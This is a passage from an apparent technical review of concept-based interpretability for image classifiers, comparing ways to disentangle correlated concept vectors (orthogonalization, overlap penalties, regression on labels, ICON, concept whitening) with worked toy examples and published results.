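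The accuracy measurements cannot be used to answer this question. For each classifier, Rane and colleagues subtracted its accuracy on images without lenses from its accuracy on test images with the same share of lenses as its training set. For the classifier trained without lenses, these are the same images, so the difference is zero by definition. Comparing the classifier's melanoma output for each image with and without the inserted lens would be a better check, and it would need no new data because the experimenters have both versions of every image.

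The linear probe's score rose while the classifier stayed the same, so the case against the probe holds even if the lens's true effect is not exactly zero. The scores from the concept vectors had no steady trend, so calling them false positives depends much more on assuming that the lens has no effect. If the lens has a small but consistent effect, TCAV could give the correct sign but far too high an importance.

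Rane and colleagues also checked that ICON can detect a shortcut when there is one. They trained ten classifiers with the lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images and audited them on the same test set. ICON's share for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. The lens's contribution to accuracy rose from 0.2 percentage points in the 10% classifier to 7.0 points in the 90% classifier. The raw scores from the linear probe and the mean-difference vector also rose, but mostly between the first two classifiers, so they barely distinguished a weak shortcut from a strong one.

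This check used only the audit set with the lowest correlation, 0.30. When several variables share variance, ICON assigns it to the one that contributes most, so it might miss a classifier's reliance on the lens when the lens and melanoma almost always occur together. Auditing the same ten classifiers at a correlation of 0.94 would test this.

### Simulated cases with a known answer

In a separate experiment, Rane and colleagues generated simple images from 100 concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the image, so their true importance was zero. Sixty of these 85 were correlated, at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, with a concept that did influence the image. The linear probe gave the concepts correlated at 0.6 between 8 and 12 times as much importance as uncorrelated concepts. For ICON, the ratio was between 1.0 and 1.2.

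Concept vectors are especially misleading when a concept does not influence the image. Such a concept has no direction of its own, so $u_1$ is zero and its mean-difference vector is $d\,u_2$. Apart from noise, this vector points in the same direction as the correlated concept's vector, so it gets the same TCAV score whether the correlation is 0.2 or 0.6.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports a milder case in synthetic images, which were made to compare predicted importance with measured causal effects. In one experiment, the images differed in whether a rectangle was striped or solid. The top concepts were "bars" and "cube", and the expected concept names were not significantly important. "Cube" probably got credit for the solid surface because all the shapes were rectangular.

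## Making concept vectors orthogonal

One remedy for overlapping concept vectors is orthogonalization, which turns them until they are perpendicular. It needs no new images, but it can give the right vectors only if the network encodes the two concepts along perpendicular directions. Even then, most perpendicular pairs of vectors don't match the directions the network uses.

### Subtracting a projection

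The simplest procedure is a step of the Gram-Schmidt process from linear algebra. It keeps one vector fixed and subtracts from the other its projection, which is the part that lies along the fixed vector. For the mean-difference vectors of the running example, $v_s=(1,0.5)$ for stripes and $v_a=(0.5,1)$ for animals, this gives

$$v_s'=v_s-\frac{v_s\cdot v_a}{\|v_a\|^2}\,v_a=(1,\,0.5)-0.8\,(0.5,\,1)=(0.6,\,-0.3)$$

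The new vector is perpendicular to the estimated "animal" vector, but not to the network's animal direction, (0, 1). The animal-only model's sensitivity to "striped" changes from 0.5 to −0.3, and its TCAV score changes from 1 to 0. The model ignores stripes, but an analyst using these scores would first conclude that stripes always favour "zebra", and then that they always count against it.

If the network's directions are perpendicular and equally long, and both vectors have the same leak $d$, the result always points along $u_1-d\,u_2$. The leak keeps its relative size but changes sign, so even a leak of 0.05 takes the score from 1 to 0.

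The result also depends on which vector stays fixed, as *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification* (2025), a quantum physics paper, illustrates with two vectors. If the analyst fixes the "striped" vector instead, it keeps its leak and the "animal" vector becomes (−0.3, 0.6). With 40 concepts, the first vector in the order doesn't change, while the last loses its projections on the other 39.

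Projection works when the fixed vector is clean and the network's directions are perpendicular. For example, subtracting from (1, 0.5) its projection on (0, 1) gives (1, 0). Projection also suits tasks in which the concepts have different roles. *RASteer* (2026), a method for erasing a concept from an image generator, finds the space spanned by the vectors of all the concepts it should keep. It then removes a fraction of the target vector's component in this space, and this fraction can vary between layers and image generation steps.

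This protects the other concepts only to the extent that their vectors are accurate. Suppose an analyst wants to erase stripes and keep animals, but uses the leaky "animal" vector. Removing the component of a horse's activation along (0.6, −0.3) changes the activation from (0, 1) to (0.4, 0.8), which reduces its animal component and adds a stripes component.

### Turning both vectors equally

Symmetric orthogonalization, which the chemist Per-Olov Löwdin introduced, has no order. If the rows of $V$ are the concept vectors, the new vectors are the rows of

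$$V'=(VV^\top)^{-1/2}\,V$$

The formula gives the perpendicular unit vectors with the smallest total squared distance from the originals. If the two original vectors have equal length, it turns both outwards by the same angle. The vectors in the running example are 37 degrees apart, so each turns by about 27 degrees, to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the network's own directions for the two concepts. The method recovers these directions because each original vector contains an equal amount of the other concept's direction.

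The table compares this case with two others. In each, projection keeps the "animal" vector fixed.

| Estimated vectors for stripes and animals | The network's directions | "Striped" after projection | Both vectors after symmetric orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.6, −0.3) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.97, 0.24) and (−0.24, 0.97) |
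| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (0.64, −0.48) | (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95) |

The case in the middle row can arise when an analyst gathers a separate probe set for each concept and balances only the one for animals, so that only the "striped" vector is wrong. Symmetric orthogonalization splits the correction between the two vectors, which leaves half of the leak in the "striped" vector and adds a new leak to the "animal" vector. A model that uses only stripes then has a sensitivity of −0.24 to animals instead of the correct value of 0.

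In the last row, the network's own directions overlap and both estimates are correct. Symmetric orthogonalization turns each estimate 18 degrees away from its correct direction. It returns the same pair if the probe set has the imbalance of the running example, because it removes all overlap between the estimates, whether that overlap comes from the network or from the leak. The projected vector, (0.64, −0.48), is parallel to the classifier weights found earlier for these directions, so it is better suited to detecting stripes than to describing how they move the activation.

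*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) changes the coordinates instead of the vectors. It maps steering vectors, which people add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour, each to its own perpendicular axis. It then rescales the axes so that +1 and −1 represent opposite poles of a concept. The order of the concepts doesn't matter, and changing one coordinate doesn't change the others. But moving along the "striped" coordinate still adds a multiple of (1, 0.5) to the original activation, including the leak. The coordinates would also be misleading as measurements, because before any rescaling a horse would have a "striped" coordinate of −0.67 and a mug would have one of 0.

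### A penalty on overlap

Erogullari and colleagues train all the concept vectors together, with a penalty on the angles between them. They start from the pattern loss of Pahde and colleagues. Let $Z$ contain one activation per row and let $t$ be the column of labels, +1 for images with the concept and −1 for the rest. The loss measures how badly the labels reconstruct the activations:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CAV}}=\|Z-t\,w^\top-\mathbf b\|^2$$

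Here $w$ is the concept vector and $\mathbf b$ is an offset shared by all images. The best $w$ is half the mean-difference vector, so the starting point has the same leakage as the mean-difference vector.

The penalty compares the table of cosines with the one that perpendicular vectors would have:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\|CC^\top-I\|_F^2$$

The rows of $C$ are the concept vectors scaled to length 1, so $CC^\top$ contains the cosines between them. The matrix $I$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. In the running example, the penalty is $2\times0.8^2=1.28$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much right angles matter relative to reconstructing the activations. With $\alpha=0$, training gives the ordinary concept vectors. Erogullari and colleagues warn that as $\alpha$ grows without limit, training will probably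 produce perpendicular vectors that have nothing to do with the concepts.

A targeted version multiplies chosen entries of $CC^\top-I$ by a factor $\beta$. Because the entries are squared afterwards, $\beta=100$ makes a pair's penalty 10,000 times as large. A value below 1 relaxes the penalty, so an analyst can exempt concepts that should overlap.

To avoid damaging the vectors, the researchers monitor each vector's AUROC for its own concept. They suggest stopping when the average AUROC falls below a threshold, or when the average drop or the largest drop for any concept exceeds a limit.

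In the linear model, this objective can do better than symmetric orthogonalization. For example, if 20 of 100 images are striped, 50 show animals and 18 are in both groups, the mean-difference vectors are (1, 0.5) for stripes and (0.32, 1) for animals. Symmetric orthogonalization leaves a leak of 0.09 in the "striped" vector, enough for a TCAV score of 1. The pattern loss weights each concept by the variance of its label, which is 0.16 for stripes and 0.25 for animals. Both weighted leaks are then 0.08 (0.16 × 0.5 and 0.25 × 0.32), so the best perpendicular pair is exactly (1, 0) and (0, 1). This works for any two concepts, however common or strong, if the network's directions are perpendicular, no third concept interferes and both vectors come from the same images.

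### Results on faces and birds

The researchers tested the method with VGG16 and ResNet18 networks on the CelebA photographs and on FunnyBirds, the synthetic birds with linked beaks and tails. For each pairing of network and dataset, they computed ordinary concept vectors at the last convolutional layer and fine-tuned them for 300 epochs. They set $\alpha$ to 0.1 for VGG16 on FunnyBirds and to 0.01 for the other three pairings.

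All four sets of vectors became orthogonal or nearly orthogonal, and the block patterns in the CelebA cosine matrix disappeared. In most runs, the average AUROC rose at first, then declined slowly and settled slightly below its starting value.

The change in AUROC varied between concepts, which the average does not show. For VGG16 on CelebA, "pale skin" gained the most AUROC, "young" lost the most and "black hair" changed the least. In both the block of attributes associated with women and the block associated with men, AUROC rose for some attributes and fell for others.

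In a separate test, the researchers started from random vectors and varied $\alpha$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$. Between $10^{-4}$ and 1, the vectors became perpendicular and their average AUROC was slightly higher than without the penalty. Above that range, the AUROC dropped sharply. This test covered only VGG16 on CelebA, so the range may not apply to other networks, especially since the size of the pattern loss depends on the scale of the activations.

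Erogullari and colleagues also made heatmaps by tracing the dot product of an image's activation and a concept vector back to the pixels that contributed to it. With the perpendicular vectors, the negative relevance between "blond hair" and "necktie" largely disappeared, while the heatmaps still highlighted the right regions. They describe the earlier pattern as the model using one concept as a sign that the other is absent, but the heatmaps explain the dot product, not the model's prediction. Since the model was the same before and after, the change is evidence that the vectors improved and doesn't show what the model relies on.

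### Adding a necktie and removing a timestamp

Changing an image tests isolation more directly than ranking images. To add neckties to images of faces, the researchers used a diffusion autoencoder, an image generator that encodes a face as a compact description of its content plus finer random detail. They estimated "necktie" vectors for the content description, added them to it in different amounts and decoded the results. Both the ordinary and the perpendicular vector added a necktie, but the perpendicular one mostly avoided adding unwanted moustaches and eyeglasses as well.

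This is good evidence that the penalty removed something unwanted from the "necktie" vector. But it consists of a few example faces, without a count of how often moustaches appeared. A stronger test would apply both vectors to several hundred faces, choose step sizes that add equally visible neckties, and use a separate classifier to record every other attribute that changed.

In the removal experiment, the researchers trained a VGG16 network to recognise blond hair using the faces with artificial timestamps and white boxes described earlier, where the timestamp could serve as a shortcut. They trained concept vectors for all 40 attributes and the two artifacts, using the targeted penalty with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=100$. They then subtracted the "timestamp" component from the activations whenever the network made a prediction.

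The uncorrected network did poorly on images that all had timestamps. Removing the ordinary vector helped slightly but substantially lowered accuracy on images without artifacts. Removing the perpendicular vector gave good accuracy on both sets of images. A larger share of the heatmap's relevance also fell on the timestamp itself.

The leak explains why performance drops on clean images. The ordinary "timestamp" vector contains a large share of the network's direction for blond hair, so removing it also removes much of the evidence the network needs. The orthogonality penalty is a plausible fix here because timestamps and hair colour are unrelated features, which a network could easily represent separately. The experiment tested only one shortcut, designed by the researchers, so it is weaker evidence about concepts that resemble each other.

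### Classification quality does not measure isolation

The AUROC figures show that the perpendicular vectors still detect their concepts, but they don't show whether the vectors also detect other concepts. On the 80 images of the running example, (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0.6, −0.3) all have an AUROC of 1 for stripes, because each ranks every striped image above every unstriped one, but only (1, 0) is clean.

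With noisy activations, a leaky vector can even score better than a clean one, because animals are evidence of stripes in this set. Suppose each number has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. As the leak shrinks, the AUROC for stripes changes as follows:

| "Striped" vector | AUROC for stripes |
|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), the ordinary mean difference | 0.929 |
| (1, 0.29), the best linear classifier | 0.934 |
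| (1, 0), the clean vector | 0.921 |

The AUROC rises and then falls to slightly below its starting value, as it did in most of the published runs. Erogullari and colleagues think the early rise occurs because training the vectors jointly makes better use of the space. The toy calculation suggests a simpler reason, that a mean-difference vector gives more weight to correlated concepts than is useful even for classification. In the same calculation, stopping early at the peak would leave a leak of 0.29. The small drop after the peak results from isolating the concept on correlated images.

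Real networks show the same disconnect between classification quality and side effects. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, compared 16 ways of computing concept vectors for large pretrained vision models. To measure side effects, they removed each concept's direction from images that lacked the concept and recorded the loss of accuracy on another task, which they call collateral damage. For CelebA, the task was to predict the label "male". These are some of their results for the model DINOv2:

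| Method | AUROC for its own concept | Highest cosine with another concept | Collateral damage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.83 | 0.82 | 15.3 |
| AurA, which weights each number in the activation by how well it detects the concept | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Mean-difference vectors and AurA have the same AUROC, but the damage they cause differs by a factor of about 25. AurA has a slightly higher cosine, so a large overlap does not always cause damage. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that AUROC and a related classification measure cannot replace tests of entanglement or damage.

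The support vector machine achieved low overlap and almost no damage without any penalty on angles, as one would expect if its weights correct for the other concepts. Erogullari and colleagues compared their vectors only with ordinary pattern vectors, so it is unclear how much the penalty would improve on an ordinary classifier. The main SwordBench comparison does not include their method, and there appears to be no independent replication of it.

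But low damage doesn't show that a vector removes its concept, because a vector that removes nothing also does no damage. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested removal in another model, SigLIP, using pairs of images that differ only in a watermark. In one test, a watermark lowered the accuracy on its class. Removing the mean-difference vector left 11% of this loss, while removing the support vector machine's vector left 39%. In a second test, the figures were 19% and 69%. When the images isolate the concept, mean differences pick up little from other concepts and describe the concept's effect better than classifier weights do.

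### Concepts that should not be perpendicular

Making concept vectors perpendicular can conflict with what the concepts mean. For example, CelebA has separate labels for "goatee" and "no beard". A person with a goatee has a beard, so moving an activation towards "no beard" should remove goatees. But if the two vectors are perpendicular, moving the activation along one doesn't change its dot product with the other.

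Mutually exclusive concepts also cause a mathematical problem. If every bird has exactly one of four beaks, the four mean-difference vectors lie in a three-dimensional space, because each compares one beak with the others. Four vectors can't all be perpendicular in three dimensions, so the penalty has to turn them towards an extra direction that doesn't distinguish the beaks. In the simplest case, with four equally common and equally distinct beaks, each vector has to turn by 30 degrees. The pattern loss doesn't favour any particular extra direction, so the result may depend on the starting values. AUROC would barely change, but a model's sensitivity to the extra direction would count towards its measured sensitivity to every beak.

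Orthogonalization also works poorly when the vectors share a concept missing from the list. Suppose the stripes and animals vectors contain none of each other's concept, but both contain 0.5 of an unlabelled grass direction. In (stripes, animals, grass) coordinates, they are (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5), with a cosine of 0.2. The closest perpendicular pair of unit vectors is about (0.91, −0.09, 0.41) and (−0.09, 0.91, 0.41). Most of the grass remains, and each vector now contains a negative amount of the other concept.

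Researchers disagree about whether networks tend to represent concepts along perpendicular directions. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that a vision model must do so to handle combinations of concepts it has not seen. In its proof, changing one concept moves the activation along that concept's own classifier weights and leaves the predictions for all other concepts unchanged. If a network meets these conditions, making its concept vectors orthogonal is the right goal. But entanglement is most worrying in networks that have seen few unusual combinations, and those networks are the least likely to meet the conditions. In the text networks studied by Prieto and colleagues, for example, the directions overlap.

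Rane and colleagues, including Pahde and Samek, who helped develop the orthogonality penalty, now argue that forcing concepts to be orthogonal treats only one symptom of the real mistake, which is analysing each concept in isolation. This criticism is slightly overstated, because the penalty does train the vectors together. But the pattern loss for each concept still uses only that concept's labels, and the penalty uses only the angles between vectors. Neither uses information about which concepts occur together in which images, whereas a regression on all the concepts does.

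### Right angles and independence

Two concepts can be statistically dependent even when their vectors are perpendicular. They are independent only if images with one concept are as likely to have the other as images without it. In the running example, the correct vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, but the concepts have a correlation of 0.5 in the 80 images. The dot products with the two vectors have the same correlation, as they should.

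*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) interprets orthogonality between two concept vectors only as the absence of cross-talk, meaning that moving along one vector does not change the value measured along the other. The concepts may still be logically related, correlated in the data or causally connected inside the model.

Angles correspond to correlations after whitening the activations. Whitening subtracts the mean activation and multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ with $W^\top W=\Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each coordinate then has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. In these coordinates, the cosine between two directions equals the correlation between their readings across the images, so orthogonal directions have uncorrelated readings.

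Making the readings uncorrelated is the wrong goal if the concepts are correlated, because correct readings of correlated concepts are also correlated. For the 80 images, the whitened axes closest to the original ones give a stripe reading equal to the first number minus 0.27 times the second, and an animal reading equal to the second minus 0.27 times the first. These readings are uncorrelated, but a horse now has a stripe reading of −0.27 and a mug has 0, although neither has stripes.

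Uncorrelated readings may still depend on each other. For example, blurred photographs might give weak readings on both axes, while sharp ones might give strong readings, positive or negative. The size of one reading would then predict the size of the other, even with a correlation of zero. If activations are normally distributed, uncorrelated readings are independent, and *CausalAdv* (2021) proves that a right angle in covariance-weighted coordinates implies independence in this case, but real activations may not be normally distributed.

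Whitening also leaves the choice of axes open, because any rotation of whitened activations is still white. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) uses a theorem by Comon to show that if the true concepts are independent and not normally distributed, every rotation makes them dependent unless it only reorders the axes or reverses their signs. The readings stay uncorrelated under every rotation, so correlation can't be used to identify the right one.

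The angle between two concept vectors depends on the coordinates, as *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) stresses for overlapping features. For example, if we subtract 0.75 times the second coordinate from the first, then multiply the second by 1.25, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) become (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate keeps every output the same. The network's behaviour therefore does not determine whether the concepts are perpendicular.

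Some researchers choose coordinates in which unrelated concepts should be perpendicular. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes one such choice for language models, a whitening transformation computed from the model's vectors for every word and word fragment in its vocabulary. The evidence that unrelated concepts are perpendicular in these coordinates is weaker than it first appeared. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), later work found that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in spaces with so many dimensions.

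### Concept whitening changes the network

An earlier method builds the right angles into the network. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaced a batch normalization layer, which standardizes each channel separately, with a module that whitens the activations and then rotates them. The rotation $Q$ maximises the average activation of each concept's examples along an axis reserved for that concept, while all the axes stay perpendicular:

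$$\max_{Q}\;\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j^\top\,\bar z_j\qquad\text{with } Q^\top Q=I$$

Here $q_j$ is the axis for concept $j$ and $\bar z_j$ is the average whitened activation of its examples. The network trains on its main task as usual, and after every 20 batches a separate training step rotates the axes towards their concepts.

On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, one extra epoch of training kept the accuracy of four standard networks within one percentage point of the original. For example, ResNet18 went from 54.5% to 53.9% and ResNet50 from 54.7% to 54.9%. Chen and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 with seven concept axes and measured the cosines between activations of images with different concepts. The average was 0.05, against about 0.74 in a standard network. The higher average does not mean that the standard network's concept vectors overlapped that much because, as Chen and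 colleagues point out, activations that all lie far from zero on the same side have high cosines whatever the images show. Subtracting the mean alone would remove this effect.

Even so, the whitened axes don't isolate the concepts completely. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) applied concept whitening to a network that decides whether a handwritten digit is less than 4. Each of the three concepts could still be predicted from either of the axes assigned to the other two. In an image network, an axis has a value for each position in the image. Concept whitening uses only a single summary of these values, so the full set can still contain information about other concepts, which later layers can use.

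Concept whitening also changes the model, so unlike TCAV, it does not explain the original network. The animal-only model and the sum model use different concepts but can both classify zebras and mugs without error, so similar accuracy before and after retraining does not show that a network still relies on the same concepts. Someone who can deploy the whitened network can examine it directly. But a hospital that wants to know whether its current classifier relies on timestamps would learn only about the whitened network, which may have gained or lost that shortcut during the extra epoch of training.

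## Estimating each concept with the others held fixed

Comparing the running example's zebras with its horses gave a clean "striped" vector, (1, 0), because the comparison held the animal concept fixed. This removes the leak directly, whereas orthogonalization relies on the angle between two vectors to estimate it. It also works even if the network encodes the two concepts along overlapping directions. An analyst can hold other concepts fixed by choosing the examples or by including those concepts' labels in the calculation.

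### Choosing examples that differ in one concept

Selecting examples leaves fewer images, which makes the vector noisier. The table compares four estimates of "striped" from the 80 images, assuming that each number in the activation carries independent noise.

| Estimate | Images used | Animal component | Variance relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| All striped minus all unstriped images | 80 | 0.5 | 1 |
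| Ten images from each combination | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| Zebras minus horses | 40 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Regression on both labels (explained below) | 80 | 0 | 1.3 |

Balancing also becomes impractical as the list of concepts grows. Two concepts have four combinations, but ten have 1,024, and most of those will have no photographs.

Comparing images within one class avoids some of this labelling, because it holds fixed whatever the class has in common, named or not. Delzer and Bender point out that the images with and without the artifact must both be representative of the class. The method also needs an artifact label for every image, and they report that labelling by hand is often infeasible. They tried grouping images automatically by clustering heatmaps of the model's predictions, but this worked poorly for complex features and for very small groups, which are the ones that separate the artifact from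 the class. The method can't work for a concept that defines the class. Every zebra has stripes, for example, so the analyst has to compare images within the broader group of animals.

Unrelated variation can still tilt a classifier-weight vector even when the examples are matched. Pahde and colleagues found this tilt in a two-dimensional experiment that used images of a single class.

Editing images gives closer matches. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, made pairs of images that differed only in an artifact. They added a green box to synthetic birds and a light reflection to photographs of skin lesions. They then measured the average cosine between each vector and the change in activation within each pair, using ResNet18 networks:

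| Images used for the vector | Green box, mean difference | Green box, classifier weights | Reflection, mean difference | Reflection, classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary images with and without the artifact | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The comparison favours the edited pairs, because the mean-difference vector from a set of pairs is the average of the changes within them. Still, the vector from ordinary images was about 56 degrees away from the typical effect of adding the box (a cosine of 0.56).

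An edit can also change more than the intended concept. In one of the published examples, the green box covers much of the bird's beak. Bareeva and colleagues expect a large set of pairs to reduce this problem, but it will only do so if the box covers different things in different images. Suppose an analyst adds stripes by pasting striped cloth into photographs. Half of the photographs show an animal, and the cloth hides it in a fifth of those. The "striped" vector is then (1, −0.1), and adding more pairs doesn't correct it.

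The green box experiment also shows an overlap that careful matching doesn't remove. The researchers added the box to a third of the training images of one bird class and relabelled those images as a second class, so the network learned to predict the second class whenever it saw a box. Ordinary images of the second class scored highly on the box vector even without a box, and removing that vector from all activations cut accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 40.1%. The overlap probably arises because anything that makes a network predict a class must move the activation towards that class by the last layers. The probe images are a less likely cause, since the pairs differed only in the box and whatever it covered. If the network is the source, the overlap describes it correctly, and an analyst who wants to remove the box's influence has to allow for it.

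### Comparing related concepts with one another

Kim and colleagues proposed relative concept vectors for related concepts, such as brown and black hair, whose ordinary vectors are far from perpendicular. To get a relative vector for "striped", the analyst compares striped textures with dotted and meshed ones instead of random images. The three sets are all pictures of textures, so what they share cancels out. If the network encodes the three textures along directions $u_s$, $u_d$ and $u_m$, and the comparison set contains equal numbers of the other two, the mean-difference version is

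$$v_s=u_s-\tfrac12\,(u_d+u_m)$$

This vector measures the effect of having stripes rather than dots or mesh, so it doesn't show whether stripes matter on their own. Suppose the three directions are perpendicular and of length 1. If a model's zebra output rises equally with all three textures, its sensitivity to each relative vector is 0. If dots lower the output and the other two textures have no effect, the sensitivity is 0.5 to "striped", 0.5 to "meshed" and −1 to "dotted". An analyst who looked only at "striped" would mistake the effect of dots for an effect of stripes.

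Relative vectors have modest data requirements. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept when they used them to study the class "dumbbell", and "arms" came out as the most important of the concepts they compared. But relative vectors control only for what the sets of pictures share. If many striped pictures show zebras and the dotted ones show fabric, the vector still has an animal component.

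Another way to isolate a concept is to cut out the image regions that show it. *ConEx* uses an automatic segmentation model to find regions that match a description such as "yellow beak", and in convolutional networks it keeps only the activations that come from pixels inside the region. This suits beaks and eyes, which occupy their own part of the image, but it can't separate stripes from a striped animal, because both occupy the same pixels.

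### Regressing activations on all the labels

Regression uses all the images and needs no balanced set. It starts from the same linear model as before. Let $A$ hold the activations, one row per image, and let $T$ hold the labels, one column per concept, with the mean of every column subtracted from both. The least-squares estimate of the directions is

$$\hat U=(T^\top T)^{-1}T^\top A$$

Each row of $\hat U$ is a concept vector. The regression here predicts the activations from the concept labels, whereas a linear probe predicts a label from the activations, which gives classifier weights.

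For two concepts, the same answer follows from the mean-difference vectors. Write $d_{12}$ for the leak $d$ of concept 2 into the vector for concept 1, and $d_{21}$ for the reverse. Then

$$\hat u_1=\frac{v_1-d_{12}\,v_2}{1-d_{12}d_{21}}$$

The product $d_{12}d_{21}$ is the squared correlation, $r^2$. In the running example, both leaks are 0.5, so the "striped" vector is

$$\frac{(1,\,0.5)-0.5\,(0.5,\,1)}{0.75}=(1,\,0)$$

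and the "animal" vector is (0, 1) by the same calculation. Gram-Schmidt subtracted 0.8 times the "animal" vector, because it took the amount from the angle between the vectors. Regression takes the amount from the labels, so it also works when the network's directions overlap. If stripes move the activation by (1, 0) and animals by (0.6, 0.8), the mean-difference vectors are (1.3, 0.4) and (1.1, 0.8), and the formula returns the two true directions.

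The price is precision. If each number in the activation has noise variance $\sigma^2$, its estimated entry in the vector has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat u_1)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\mathrm{Var}(t_1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

The last factor, the variance inflation, is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. At a correlation of 0.99, an analyst therefore needs 50 times as many images to get the same precision as with uncorrelated concepts. The combined effect of the two concepts is still easy to estimate, but it is hard to tell how much of it belongs to each. If one vector contains too much of something, the other therefore probably contains too little.

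In the earlier set of 39 zebras, 1 striped shirt, 1 horse and 39 mugs, the correlation is 0.95 and the inflation is 10. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the animal-only model's sensitivity to "striped" is 0.95 ± 0.11 with the mean-difference vector and 0 ± 0.36 with regression. The regression estimate is centred on the correct value but is too uncertain to rule out a real effect of 0.5. If the analyst redraws the images many times, the regression vector gives a TCAV score of 0 about half the time and 1 the other half. The average, near 0.5, correctly indicates no evidence of an effect. The mean-difference vector would give a score of 1 almost every time.

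With more than two concepts, $r^2$ becomes the share of a label's variance that all the other labels predict together. This share can be high even if every pairwise correlation is low, so checking only pairwise correlations can miss it. For example, a concept with a correlation of 0.3 to each of ten mutually uncorrelated concepts has a combined $r^2$ of 0.9, so its variance inflation is 10.

Regression also assumes that the concepts' effects are additive. If the network has a zebra detector, half of that detector's direction still ends up in the "striped" vector from the running example. Adding a column for the combination of concepts separates out this contribution, but further inflates the variance of the estimates.

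### Concepts that nobody labelled

Regression can hold fixed only the concepts it is given. If a concept is missing from the labels, its effect moves into the vectors of the concepts that predict it. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and Rane and colleagues describe the errors of linear probes and ordinary concept vectors as cases of it, since these methods omit every concept except one. The vector from a regression is on average

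$$u_1+\sum_j \delta_j u_j$$

where the sum runs over the unlabelled concepts. The coefficient $\delta_j$ is the difference in how common concept $j$ is with and without concept 1, after the regression has accounted for the labelled concepts.

Suppose grass appears in 80% of the animal images and 20% of the others, whether or not there are stripes. The ordinary "striped" vector then contains 0.3 of the grass direction, because more of the striped images show animals. In a regression on stripes and animals, $\delta$ for grass is 0 in the "striped" vector and 0.6 in the "animal" vector, so labelling animals removes grass from "striped" even though no one has labelled grass. But if the images instead contain savannah grass, which appears in 80% of the zebra images and 20% of all the others, both regression vectors contain 0.3 of it, because the animal label no longer accounts for the link between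 stripes and grass.

Labelling errors have a similar effect, because a partly wrong label controls for only part of the concept. If one in ten of the animal labels in the running example is wrong, the regression leaves an animal component of 0.21 in the "striped" vector, compared with 0.5 when there are no animal labels. Adding more images does not reduce this bias. Error rates of this size would not be surprising in automatic labelling.

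### How ICON divides a layer's variance

ICON, the method of Rane and colleagues, returns shares of importance instead of one vector per concept. It takes the audit set's activations at one layer, the labels for all concepts, and the outcome the model is supposed to predict, such as the diagnosis. It rescales every label and every number in the activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

It then applies partial least squares, a standard method for relating two large tables whose columns are correlated. Let $H$ be the table of activations and $C$ the table of labels, including the outcome. The method looks for weights $p$ on the layer's numbers and weights $q$ on the labels that give the highest covariance:

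$$\max_{\|p\|=\|q\|=1}\ \mathrm{Cov}(Hp,\;Cq)$$

The result is a mixture of concepts, $Cq$, and a matching reading from the layer, $h=Hp$. The weights $p$ are in effect a concept vector for the mixture. ICON subtracts from $H$ everything that $h$ explains and from $C$ everything that $Cq$ explains, then searches again in what remains. It stops when a new pair would account for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables. The readings are uncorrelated with one another, so their shares of the layer's variance can be added up. The share of reading $i$ that the labels explain is

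$$\frac{\|\gamma_i\|^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h_i)\,R_i^2}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

where $\gamma_i$ records how strongly each of the layer's numbers follows the reading, and $R_i^2$ is the fraction of the reading's variance that the labels predict.

In the last step, ICON divides each share among the original concepts. It ranks the labels by their squared weights in $q$ and adds them to a regression one at a time in that order. The top-ranked label gets credit for everything it can predict, and each later label gets credit only for what it adds. ICON then sums the credit over all the readings.

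ICON reports how much the labels can't predict, which neither probes nor concept vectors measure. In the skin-cancer classifiers, this unexplained share was about 80% or more at every hidden layer, and the percentages given earlier for the lens exclude it. A large unexplained share may mean that the list is missing an important concept or that the layer encodes a listed concept non-linearly, but ICON doesn't show which.

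### Simulated images with known importance

Rane and colleagues ran their simulation with 100 concepts in ToyBrains, a program that draws small images of shapes whose colour, position and brightness depend on chosen variables. Of these concepts, 85 had no influence on the image, 13 influenced only the image, and two influenced both the image and the outcome. Another feature of the image helped to determine the outcome but had no label, so the methods could detect it only through the outcome. The researchers created six scenarios by varying the strength of each influence, and for each scenario they trained networks of five sizes from three random starts, which gave 90 models.

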